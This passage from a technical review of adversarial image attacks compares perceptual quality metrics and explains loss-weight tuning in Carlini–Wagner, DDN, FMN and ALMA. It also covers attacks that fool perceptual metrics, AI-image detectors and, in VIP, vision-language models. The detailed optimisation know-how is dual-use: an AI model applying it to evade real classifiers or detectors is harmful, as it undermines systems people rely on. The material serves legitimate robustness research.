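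RFA has the best SSIM of any attack tested and the second-worst PSNR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its perturbations are smooth and leave the structure of the image intact. When they split SSIM into its parts, RFA's structure score was 8.2% above the next best, and its contrast score was 13.6% above.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transfer success. The conflict isn't strict, because DI transfers much better than PGD and scores almost as well on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Dai and colleagues go further and argue that the conflict appears only because attacks are compared at equal budgets.

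DI has twice PGD's FID, but this may have little to do with what people see. FID uses features from an Inception network, and DI fools Inception-v3 far more often than PGD does (69.8% against 43.6%). Part of the rise in FID could be the attack's effect on the network that computes the score. CDA's extreme FID fits this explanation. Its perturbations lead the classifier to label almost all the images "harp", so they probably shift the features of the whole set in one direction.

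The ranking of attacks by image quality at one budget may not hold at another. At 8/255, PGD again has the best PSNR and LPIPS, but some gaps between the other attacks change. For example, MI and CDA have almost the same LPIPS at 8/255 (0.104 and 0.103), but CDA's is clearly worse than MI's at 16/255.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a user study at 16/255. They made 300 pairs of attacked images from each of ten photographs, covering every pairing of the 24 attacks, including each attack with itself. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged the 3,000 pairs, choosing the image with higher visual quality or answering "similar". They judged images from generator-based attacks such as CDA and BIA to be the worst, which agrees with most of the metrics.

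The study supports little beyond that broad ranking. Ten photographs is a small sample because visibility depends heavily on the picture, and judges who know what adversarial noise looks like may notice more than other people would. The pairs contained no clean images, so the study can't show whether any attack was invisible. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often each metric agreed with the judges, which would have helped readers choose between metrics.

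Software can recognise an attack even when people might not. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to tell which of the 24 attacks had produced an image. It chose correctly 60.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing, and it recognised generator-based attacks perfectly.

### Where the change falls

A change of eight levels is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass, because texture hides small differences. Visibility also depends on brightness. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) builds both effects into the budget. It uses a model from image compression to estimate each pixel's just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can detect. The model's brightness component allows 17 levels on a black background and 6 on a white one, and the model allows more where the image has texture.

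Their spatial attack replaces the single cap ε with this map of thresholds, multiplied by a constant that acts as the budget. The constant was 2.3 in the test with momentum, so a pixel could change by up to 2.3 times the amount that the model predicts is just noticeable. The changes are less visible than they would be under a uniform cap, but they can still exceed the visibility threshold.

A second version works on spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the image. It divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, as JPEG does, and scales the change to each frequency by that frequency's visibility threshold.

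Wang and colleagues set the constants so that ordinary momentum and their spatial and frequency versions of it all had an average transfer success close to 39%. Ten volunteers then saw each attacked image beside the clean one for two seconds and rated it from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 2.12 for ordinary momentum, 3.17 for the spatial version and 3.80 for the frequency version. Ratings also rose when they applied the two versions to FGSM and DI.

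The two methods have equal average success rates, but which one succeeds more often depends on the target. On ResNet-101, a normally trained network, the frequency version succeeded on 40.7% of images and ordinary momentum on 46.8%. On one adversarially trained network, the frequency version succeeded on 41.2% and ordinary momentum on 30.0%. The improvement in quality therefore came with a lower success rate on ResNet-101, despite the paper's title.

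Smoothing a perturbation can also improve image quality but reduce attack success. When *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) raised the standard deviation of the Gaussian blur in its attack from 0.3 to 1.2, LPIPS and FID fell substantially, but average transfer success dropped from 97.8% to 82.3%. Smoothness alone doesn't make a perturbation hard to see, since the generator-based attacks that Zhao and colleagues' judges liked least also produce mostly low-frequency patterns.

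### When metrics disagree

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) compares two attacks with nearly identical SSIM scores. The targeted detectors pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that AI generated the image. Both attacks increase this error so that a generated image passes as real. The latent attack disturbs the compressed version of the image, while the pixel attack directly increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction.

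At a budget of 3/255, both attacks reduced detection to roughly chance level or below. SSIM stayed around 0.96 for both, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for the latent attack and 0.38 for the pixel attack. Reporting only SSIM would therefore miss the pixel attack's greater perceptual distortion.

It is harder to say which metric is right. Demchenko and colleagues conclude that the pixel attack is more noticeable, but that attack uses LPIPS in its objective. It may affect the network behind LPIPS more than it affects what a viewer sees. Human ratings of the two sets of images would help settle the question.

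LPIPS values from different papers are comparable only if the LPIPS version and image preparation match. An LPIPS of 0.24 at 3/255 is higher than the 0.175 that Zhao and colleagues measured for PGD at 16/255, although the budget is less than a fifth as large. The two studies used different images and resolutions, and LPIPS exists in versions built on different networks.

Quality metrics can also disagree about colour changes. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs to stop people from turning them into fake videos, and makes the changes in Lab, a colour space designed around human vision. Among six methods, it had the worst SSIM (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). The paper argues that SSIM and PSNR penalise colour shifts that people hardly notice. This is plausible, but the same argument could be made for any method with a poor SSIM, so it needs evidence from human viewers.

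Wang and colleagues report a case where volunteers' ratings don't match the automatic metrics. The spatial version of FGSM scored slightly worse than ordinary DI on all three metrics, including FSIMc, a relative of SSIM (0.814 against 0.816), but volunteers rated it higher (2.88 against 2.15 on a five-point scale). The ratings come from separate rounds, so part of the gap may reflect how the volunteers used the scale, but 0.7 points is a large difference to explain that way.

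### Can an attack fool the metric?

Learned metrics such as LPIPS are neural networks, so they too have adversarial examples. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 sets of images, each containing a reference and two distorted copies. In each set, every human judge had picked the same copy as closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu added a small perturbation to that copy and checked whether the metric then ranked it as farther away than the other. With PGD, they limited the change to about 4 of the 255 levels and judged by eye that it was imperceptible.

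| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Correct rankings that PGD reversed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 79.7% | 24% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 92.4% | 78% |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 89.8% | 88% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% |

LPIPS matches human judgments much more often than SSIM does, but it is also easier to attack. DISTS does well on both agreement and robustness here, though an attack that changed a single pixel still reversed 67% of its correct rankings. The images were 64×64-pixel patches, where one pixel matters more than in a full-size photograph.

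Ghildyal and Liu aimed their attacks at the metrics, so their results don't show that an ordinary attack on a classifier fools LPIPS to the same degree. Their perturbations also made images that looked unchanged score as more distant, while someone reading an attack report worries that visibly damaged images might score as close. That second error becomes more likely when the attack is designed to keep the metric low.

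Researchers have responded by training the metrics to resist attacks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds metrics from image encoders trained this way. It also describes R-LPIPS, an earlier metric that adapts LPIPS on the same principle.

### Budgets in a perceptual distance

Some attacks put the perceptual metric into the constraint itself:

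maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to LPIPS(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here ε is a distance in LPIPS units and can't be converted into pixel levels. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed this kind of budget in 2020. According to Ghildyal and Liu, Laidlaw's team gave evidence that it covers nearly all the changes that ordinary norm-bounded attacks and small geometric distortions can make. The team also found that LPIPS correlated well with human opinion of adversarial images.

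A perceptual budget allows large pixel changes that barely affect the metric, such as a slight shift of the whole image. It is harder to enforce than an L∞ cap because the attacker can't just clip each value separately. It also gives the attacker a reason to exploit the metric's errors. If the budget is set in LPIPS, a low LPIPS score is weak evidence of quality because the attack was designed to achieve it. A fair check needs human viewers or at least a metric that the attack did not use.

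Perceptual budgets have so far been less useful for attacks meant to transfer to unseen models. Liu and colleagues note that Laidlaw's attack transfers poorly, as do most others that don't use the usual norms.

### What does a quality score support?

If two sets of attacked images come from the same photographs, and the same version of LPIPS gives them 0.07 and 0.18, the first set is less distorted according to LPIPS. Evidence from human judgements favours LPIPS or DISTS over SSIM and PSNR for such comparisons, provided the attack doesn't optimise the metric. Reporting LPIPS or DISTS together with SSIM and the L2 size also reveals cases like RFA, where a single score would mislead.

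No score in these studies marks the point at which a change becomes invisible. *RAID* treats a low LPIPS as evidence of low measured distortion and doesn't call its images imperceptible, even at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* also doesn't claim that the changes in its 8/255 images are invisible.

Claims about whether a perturbation is visible need to be tested with human viewers. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* cites a user study and the L1 and L2 norms of its perturbations as evidence that they are hard to detect.

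In a user study, the share of attacked images that people flag means little without the share of clean images they flag. If viewers flag 40% of attacked images and 38% of clean ones, they can hardly see the attack, but if they flag only 2% of clean ones, the attack is visible on a large share of images. The instructions also affect how many attacks people detect. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that first shows participants a clean image beside one attacked at 8/255, as an example of a highly perturbed image, and then asks them to judge 50 bird photographs. People who have just seen such an example will probably detect more than someone scrolling past the same picture online.

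## How does a loss weight change success and distortion?

A budget limits the change to an image directly. A loss weight only sets a price on that change, so the size of the result depends on the image, the model and the optimiser. The Carlini–Wagner attack is the standard example. Its L2 version, aimed at a target label t, looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other score − score of t, −κ)

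The scores are logits, the numbers a network computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. The distortion term ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 norm, so doubling every pixel change quadruples it. The attack loss f is a margin, the highest score among the other labels minus t's score. The constant κ, called the confidence, sets how much t's score must exceed the highest other score before f stops decreasing. At κ = 0, f stops decreasing once the two scores are equal. As before, c multiplies the attack loss.

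Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 without clipping. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score.

### The threshold on c

The toy attack in the first section succeeded only once c was large enough. To find that threshold in general, suppose κ = 0 and the attack changes a single number δ ≥ 0. The margin on the clean image is m, and each unit of change reduces it by g. The objective is then

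δ² + c · max(m − gδ, 0)

Until the label flips, the slope of this objective is 2δ − cg, which is zero at δ = cg/2. The label flips at δ = m/g. The attack gets that far only if cg/2 is at least m/g, or

c ≥ 2m/g²

Below this threshold, the attack stops at δ = cg/2, short of the decision boundary. Above it, the minimum is on the boundary, at δ = m/g, however large c becomes.

With m = 1 and g = 2, the boundary is at δ = 0.5 and the threshold weight is c = 0.5. A weight of 0.25 puts the minimum of the loss at δ = 0.25, halfway to the boundary. Weights of 0.5, 5 and 500 all put it at δ = 0.5.

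The formula also applies to whole images if the margin falls linearly. In that case, g is the L2 norm of the margin's gradient. Linearity is a fair approximation for many networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's logit changed almost linearly between clean images and their adversarial versions, with a correlation above 0.9.

The table gives three invented images attacked with c = 1. Their thresholds differ because m and g do.

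| Image | m | g | Smallest successful change, m/g | Threshold, 2m/g² | Result at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Succeeds at δ = 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fails, stopping at δ = 0.5 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Succeeds at δ = 2 |

The attack fails on image B, which needs a change of 1, but succeeds on image C, which needs a change of 2. A perfect attack with a fixed budget would succeed on B whenever it succeeded on C. Plotting success against c therefore doesn't give a success–budget curve, even with the axis rescaled, because images are successfully attacked in order of increasing 2m/g² as c rises, but in order of increasing m/g as the budget rises.

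A positive κ moves the stopping point to δ = (m + κ)/g and the threshold on c for reaching it to 2(m + κ)/g². For image A with κ = 1, the label flips at c = 0.5, but δ keeps growing with c until it reaches 1 at c = 1. Some growth in distortion after the label flips is therefore expected when κ is above zero. Attackers accept this extra distortion because a wider lead helps an adversarial example fool other models. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, transfer success rose roughly in proportion to κ and was close to 100% from about κ = 20.

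### The original sweep

Carlini and Wagner used the margin loss with κ = 0 and varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded below c = 0.1 and always succeeded above c = 1, but the mean L2 distance to the clean image grew as c rose above 1.

Success rises with c as expected, because a larger c exceeds the thresholds of more images. The thresholds don't explain why distortion also grows, since the minimum stays at the boundary once c is large enough. Newly included harder images can't explain it either, because the attack already succeeds on every image above c = 1, which leaves the optimiser as the cause. Carlini and Wagner suggest that a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent greedy, so they follow the direction that reduces the attack loss fastest and almost ignore the distortion term.

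If gradient descent on image A starts at δ = 0 with c = 5 and a step size of 0.1, the slope is −10 and the first step lands at δ = 1, twice the distance needed. The attack loss is now zero, and the distortion term shrinks δ by a fifth at each step, to 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. At 0.41, δ is back on the wrong side of the boundary, so the attack loss becomes active again, the next step raises δ to 1.33, and the run keeps crossing the boundary without converging.

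| c | First successful step | δ at that step | δ at the true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.5 |

A larger c makes the attack succeed sooner but overshoot more. The overshoot depends on both the weight and the step size, since with a step size of 0.001, c = 5 brings δ to within about 0.01 of the boundary. Saving the best successful point would also help here, because the run with c = 5 passes through 0.51. It helps less on a real image, where δ has thousands of components, because large early steps can carry the attack to a distant part of the boundary, and shrinking δ afterwards may not lead back to the nearest part.

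The practical rule from the sweep is to use the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner found that this choice gave a distance within 5% of the smallest achieved with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% of it in 98% of cases.

### Losses with no good constant

The threshold formula assumes that g stays constant throughout the attack. For some attack losses, g changes so much that no single c suits the whole run.

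One of the seven attack losses that Carlini and Wagner compared is max(0.5 − p, 0), where p is the probability that the model gives the target label. On a clean image, p is close to zero and barely responds to small changes, so the weight c must be huge to move the image. Near the boundary, p becomes far more sensitive, and the same c makes the steps reduce the attack loss with little regard to distortion. They tried values of c from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and the average for this loss was about 10⁶. With randomly chosen target labels, this loss succeeded on only 55% of attempts, while the logit margin succeeded on all of them.

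They measured the change in gradient for their version of the cross-entropy loss, which averaged 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. They argue that the attack makes progress only when c exceeds the inverse of the gradient. That requires a c of about a million at the start, although 2 would be enough at the end. This argument assumes that the loss penalizes distance itself. If it penalized squared distance, the attack would move at any c, but so little that the conclusion hardly changes. Cross-entropy still succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin.

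The distortion term can also make the loss hard to minimise. When Carlini and Wagner penalised the L∞ norm directly, gradient descent got stuck, because that norm depends only on the largest change. Reducing that change let another grow past it, and the two kept alternating as the largest. Their L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a limit τ and lowers τ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

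### Why weights cannot be compared between papers

A loss weight has units, which papers rarely state. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If one program adds up the squared changes and another averages them, the second program's distortion term is 150,528 times smaller. To solve the same problem, the weight c must shrink by the same factor, from 1 in the first program to about 0.0000066 in the second. If someone copied c = 1 into the second program, the distortion term would have almost no effect on the attack.

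The weight c also depends on the pixel range. Moving from a 0–1 scale to 0–255 multiplies every squared change by 255², or 65,025, so c must grow by the same factor if the network's logits are unchanged. Equivalent weights differ by a factor of almost ten billion between a program that averages the squared changes on the 0–1 scale and one that sums them on the 0–255 scale.

The scale of the attack loss depends on the model. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's softened outputs, raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. If m and g both grow by that factor of 83, the threshold for c, 2m/g², falls by the same factor, while the smallest successful change, m/g, stays the same. A fixed c would then seem more effective on the defended network, even though the network's robustness had not changed.

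Perceptual metrics have their own scales. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, put a weight λ on an SSIM term and tried constants from 400 to 9,999. These values can't be compared directly with c = 1, because SSIM can't exceed 1, the attack loss has a different scale, and λ multiplies the quality term rather than the attack loss. To interpret a weight, a reader needs the full formula, the pixel range and a statement of whether each term is a sum or a mean.

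### What a weighted sum can miss

Even a perfect optimiser can't reach every useful compromise by varying c. Suppose an attack on one image has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Distortion D | Attack loss f | Weighted sum D + c·f |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 | 4c |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2c |
| R | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Q is a sensible compromise, since neither P nor R beats it on both measures, but no weight c gives it the lowest sum. Q has a lower sum than P only if c is above 1.5, and a lower sum than R only if c is below 0.5. As c rises past 1, the attack switches directly from P to R.

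On a plot of attack loss against distortion, minimizing a weighted sum selects the first point that a sloping straight line touches as it moves in from the lower left, and c sets the line's slope. Q lies above the line joining P and R, so the moving line always touches P or R before Q. Whenever the trade-off curve bulges away from the origin like this, which is quite possible for a neural network, no value of c selects the points on the bulge. A sweep over c then shows a jump in distortion, and adding more values of c doesn't fill the gap.

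Limiting either D or f can select Q. Under the cap D ≤ 3, Q has the lowest attack loss, f. Alternatively, the attack can minimize D + c · max(f − 2, 0), which gives no reward for reducing f below 2. The three sums are then 2c, 3 and 4, so Q has the lowest sum for any c above 1.5. The constant κ similarly changes the level at which the reward stops.

The gap is usually harmless if the attacker only wants the smallest successful change. In the example, that change is R, and the attack finds it with any c above 1. The gap matters when the attacker wants a particular compromise, such as the strongest attack at a chosen image quality.

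### Searching for c on each image

Carlini and Wagner handle the differences between images with a binary search over c for each image. The attack runs to completion at one value of c. If it fails, the next run uses a larger value, and if it succeeds, a smaller one. Suppose that on image A, c = 0.1 fails and c = 1 succeeds. The search then tries 0.55 (success), 0.325 (failure), 0.4375 (failure) and 0.494 (failure), so four runs narrow the threshold to between 0.494 and 0.55.

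The search for the loss weight c must cover a wide range because the best value varies between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best c for each MNIST image and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Attacks on networks trained on adversarial images often required larger values.

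Searching for c is slow because each trial value requires a complete attack. With nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) mentions fixing c to speed up the attack, but this can make the results much worse. When Rony and colleagues limited the attack to 100 iterations with one c tuned for ImageNet, the mean L2 norm of its perturbations was 0.99, compared with 0.47 for the full search. On MNIST, with each image's hardest target label, the attack with a tuned fixed c succeeded only 31.7% of the time. Splitting the 100 iterations into four search steps of 25 raised the success rate to 69.9%, but nearly doubled the mean norm of the successful attacks.

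The search also leaves other settings to choose, and Papernot and colleagues list the confidence, the learning rate, the number of search steps, the iterations per step and the initial c. The learning rate mattered most in the tests in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019). Setting it wrong by a factor of ten worsened the attack's performance by almost 50%, and larger errors made the attack fail completely.

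A thorough search over the loss weight can't make an attack succeed if its gradients don't lead toward an adversarial example. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on four MNIST networks. On CROWN-IBP, a network trained with provable bounds on its errors, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 2.61% of images with up to 1,000 iterations per search step and on 2.63% with up to 10,000. On the other three networks it succeeded almost every time. The paper's summary gives the geometric mean of the four success rates, 40%, which is far from the rate on any of the networks.

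### DDN: adjust the size directly

Rony and colleagues' 2018 paper introduced DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which has no loss weight. It keeps a current radius and raises or lowers it according to whether the attack is succeeding:

1. Start from the clean image with a radius of 1, measured in the L2 norm.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to the current step length, which falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and add it to δ.
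3. Reduce the radius by 5% if the current image fools the model, or increase it by 5% if it doesn't.
4. Rescale δ so that its L2 norm equals the radius, then clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to whole levels.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps and return the smallest change that succeeded.

On image A, the attack succeeds at a radius of 1, and 13 reductions shrink the radius to 0.513. The next reduction takes it to 0.488, where the attack fails, and the following increase brings it back to 0.512. Each such pair of steps lowers the radius by 0.25%, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius approaches 0.5.

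When an attack stops exactly at the decision boundary, saving the image as whole pixel levels can push it back to the correct label. Rounding inside the loop avoids this. Carlini and Wagner instead round at the end and then, where necessary, change pixel values one at a time until the attack works again.

DDN's main advantage was speed. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 steps took under ten minutes and gave a mean L2 norm of 0.38, lower than the 0.47 that the Carlini–Wagner attack reached in 35 hours. DDN's success rate was 99.6% with 100 steps and 100% with 300. On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN gave a mean norm about 4% larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack achieved with about 54,000 gradient computations.

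The user still has to choose the starting radius, the 5% factor, the step length and the number of steps. These are easier to set than c because they refer to distances. The 5% factor, for example, comes from calculating that a hundred successive reductions take a radius of 1 down to about 0.006, or one and a half pixel levels, which is small enough for the attack to find a one-level change to a single value. DDN's main limitation is that it works only for the L2 norm.

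### FMN: the same idea for other norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the L∞ and L1 norms and to L0, the number of changed values. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) alternates between two updates.

The first update sets the radius. Until the attack has succeeded once, the radius is the current norm of δ plus an estimate of the distance to the boundary, which FMN calculates by dividing the current margin by the size of its gradient. For image A the estimate is 1/2 = 0.5, which is exact because the margin is linear. After a success, FMN shrinks the radius by a small fraction and never lets it exceed the smallest successful norm found so far. If a later step fails, FMN enlarges the radius, also by a small fraction.

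FMN's second update takes a gradient step on the logit margin and projects δ back if it falls outside the radius. DDN always rescales δ to the exact radius, which Pintor and colleagues say hinders the search in other norms. FMN also makes smaller radius changes as the run goes on, while DDN keeps them at 5%, so FMN's δ gradually stops swinging across the boundary.

FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps to get within 10% of its final result. It matched or beat PGD at the fixed budgets that Pintor and colleagues checked on two ImageNet networks.

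Removing c also made the attacks less sensitive to their remaining settings. Pintor and colleagues tuned the attacks separately for each image, then repeated the test with one configuration per attack for the whole dataset. The table gives the median L2 norm on two CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacked images, where a lower norm means a better attack.

| Attack | Mądry and colleagues' network: tuned per image | One configuration | Second network: tuned per image | One configuration |
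|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The Carlini–Wagner runs used a nine-step search for c in both cases. The initial c and the step size changed, and fixing them for the whole dataset raised the median by 28% and 35%. Fixing the settings hurt DDN even less than FMN here, although Pintor and colleagues present robustness to settings as one of FMN's advantages.

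Brendel and colleagues' attack also avoids c. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary towards the clean image, with a limit on the length of each step. They report that changing this limit a hundredfold in either direction reduced performance by less than 15%. Pintor and colleagues found the attack more sensitive to its settings. On Mądry's network, its median norm rose from 0.63 to 0.86 when they used one configuration for all images. Part of the difference may come from the starting images, since Brendel and colleagues also found that their attack got worse with fewer restarts.

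FMN still needs a set number of steps and initial values for its step length and radius changes. *HO-FMN* (2024) tunes FMN's settings automatically. FMN can also fail to find an adversarial image. In Rony and colleagues' 2020 tests with the L2 norm, FMN with 1,000 steps succeeded on 89% of images against CROWN-IBP. The tests did not cap the size of the change, so the other 11% are failures of the search.

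An attack's code can affect its results as much as its settings do. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes to the best results from all the attacks they tested, with 100 as a perfect score. On one model, the original FMN code scored 97.6 in the L2 norm, but the version in the Foolbox library scored 66.2. Their success rates were 99.6% and 100%, so success rates alone would not have revealed the difference.

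### ALMA: let the weight adapt

DDN and FMN project δ back to a given norm, which is easy for L2 but not for a metric such as LPIPS. ALMA, the attack in Rony and colleagues' 2020 paper, instead keeps the loss weight and adjusts it at every step, so it works with any distance that has a gradient. It borrows from augmented Lagrangian methods, which minimise one quantity while holding another below a limit.

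ALMA minimises the distance D subject to d < 0, which holds when the model misclassifies the image. Here d is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 83 leaves d unchanged, so d avoids the scale problem caused by defensive distillation.

The penalty for violating the condition depends on a multiplier μ, which acts as the weight on the attack loss, and on a second number ρ, which makes the penalty steeper. Each step works as follows:

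1. Compute d for the current image.
2. Take the slope of the penalty at d as a proposed new μ. The slope is larger than μ while the attack is failing and smaller once it succeeds.
3. Move μ part of the way to the proposed value.
4. Take a gradient step on D plus the penalty, and clip the image to the valid range.
5. Every ten steps, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has never succeeded and d has not fallen by at least 5%.

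With μ = 1 and ρ = 1, an image at d = 1 gives a slope of 3.5. In a 1,000-step run, μ moves a tenth of the way from 1 to 3.5, reaching 1.25. If the image were already misclassified, with d = −1, the slope would be 0.25 and μ would fall to 0.925. Moving μ only part of the way matters because the raw slopes spike. On one MNIST image, smoothing them lowered the final L2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with Carlini–Wagner attacks adapted to each distance. ALMA used 1,000 steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attacks used about 5,000 to 8,000 model evaluations. Each figure in the table combines the median distances on three networks, and every attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images. CIEDE2000 is a formula for perceived colour difference.

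| Distance | CIFAR-10: Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10: ALMA | ImageNet: Carlini–Wagner | ImageNet: ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS | 0.0047 | 0.0060 | 0.0207 | 0.0113 |

ALMA found smaller changes in five of the six comparisons, and on CROWN-IBP it succeeded on every image. However, it needs enough steps to find small changes. Its median L2 norm on that network was 1.26 with 1,000 steps and 4.96 with 100.

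ALMA has more constants than the attack it replaces, including the starting values of μ and ρ, the limits on μ, the growth factor of 1.2 and the ten-step interval. Rony and colleagues kept these the same in every experiment. They changed only the smoothing, which depends on the number of steps, and the size of the first step, which depends on the distance. They suggest a first step of about a tenth of the expected final distance, so the user needs a rough estimate of that distance in advance.

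### Replacing the weight with a quality target

The same approach works for attacks that must keep a chosen image quality. Yang and colleagues add an SSIM term to transfer attacks and adjust its weight λ separately for each image. They choose a target SSIM, T, then lower λ when the image scores above T to strengthen the attack, and raise it when the image scores below T to restore quality. In a plot of attack success against SSIM, this did better than any of the constant weights from 400 to 9,999.

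With the momentum attack MI at a budget of 16/255, average SSIM was 0.69 and success on three target networks was 92% to 93%. Adding the adaptive term with T = 0.92 raised SSIM to 0.92 at almost the same success rates. LPIPS is the fairer measure because the attack optimises SSIM, and it improved only modestly, from 0.376 to 0.333. For the attack DI, LPIPS fell much more, from 0.415 to 0.244, at nearly the same success rates.

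T is easier to choose than λ because its scale is the same for every image and model, but it is a target that the attack can miss. With T = 0.999, average SSIM was 0.984, so a report should give both T and the SSIM achieved.

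## How sensitive are attacks with several loss terms?

The Carlini–Wagner attack has one loss weight, but many recent attacks add up three or more terms, each with its own weight. An attack is sensitive to a weight if a moderate change, such as doubling it, noticeably alters success or image quality. In sweeps from 2025 and 2026, some weights hardly matter once they are above zero, while others ruin the attack when set slightly above their best value.

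### A penalty with a wide useful range

Dai and colleagues apply their penalty λ‖δ‖∞ to existing transfer attacks with a method called ST. ST keeps a second array v, the same size as the image, which builds up where the perturbation has been large, and subtracts it from the attack's next step. The weight λ limits the sum of the absolute values in v. Larger images need a larger limit, so they set λ̄, the limit per pixel value. For a 224×224 colour image, λ̄ = 2.4 means λ is about 361,000.

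In tests of λ̄ from 0.1 to 5.0, with MI as the base attack and a budget of 16/255, raising λ̄ from small to moderate values improved image quality substantially while attack success stayed roughly level. Values between 0.5 and 3.0 gave the best compromise. Above 3.0, attack success and perturbation size both fell sharply, probably because v had grown large enough to cancel the attack's steps.

At λ̄ = 2.4, LPIPS was 0.198, compared with 0.289 for plain MI, and average success was slightly higher (44.2% against 42.9%). A smaller budget would also have improved the images, so Dai and colleagues varied plain MI's budget from 2/255 to 16/255. At similar image quality, ST succeeded more often than plain MI.

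ST has two further settings, β and ρ. β controls how quickly v responds to the perturbation. ρ controls how far each update moves from the old values towards the new ones. An update reaches the new values when ρ = 1 and overshoots them when ρ is larger.

| Setting | Range swept | Useful range | Top of useful range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ̄ | 0.1–5.0 | 0.5–3.0 | 6.0 |
| β | 20–300 | 60–260 | 4.3 |
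| ρ | 0.2–2.0 | 0.8–1.4 | 1.8 |

Dai and colleagues call λ̄ the main trade-off control and describe the useful ranges of β and ρ as relatively broad. The range of λ̄ is proportionally the widest of the three, but image quality changes a great deal within it, while β and ρ make only small adjustments. A statement about sensitivity therefore needs to include both the size of the effect and the width of the range.

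The useful range of λ̄ for MI doesn't carry over to other attacks. Dai and colleagues used the evaluation images to choose a separate λ̄ for each of seven base attacks. The values ran from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, a much stronger attack, and both lie outside MI's range. ST's effect also depends on the surrogate. Averaged over PGD, OPS and a third attack, ST lowered LPIPS by 12% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but only 7% with a vision transformer. Dai and colleagues suspect that the settings need retuning for the transformer.

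### A weight that only has to be above zero

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) hides one object in a photograph from models that answer questions about images. These models divide the image into patches. Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the others, and value vectors carry the information it contributes. One term of the VIP loss reduces the attention to the object's patches, and the other, multiplied by λv, shrinks their value vectors. Both are attack losses, and the main tests use no distortion term and no cap on the perturbation.

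The researchers asked each model whether the object was in the image. The models had recognised all 1,000 objects before the attack, so a lower detection rate means a stronger attack.

| λv | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-BLIP | 28.6% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 10.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| BLIP2-T5 | 14.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Adding the value term clearly helps, but changing its weight over a 50-fold range makes no visible difference. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a 10% rate is about one percentage point, so chance could explain the variation among the positive weights. LPIPS varies just as little across these weights.

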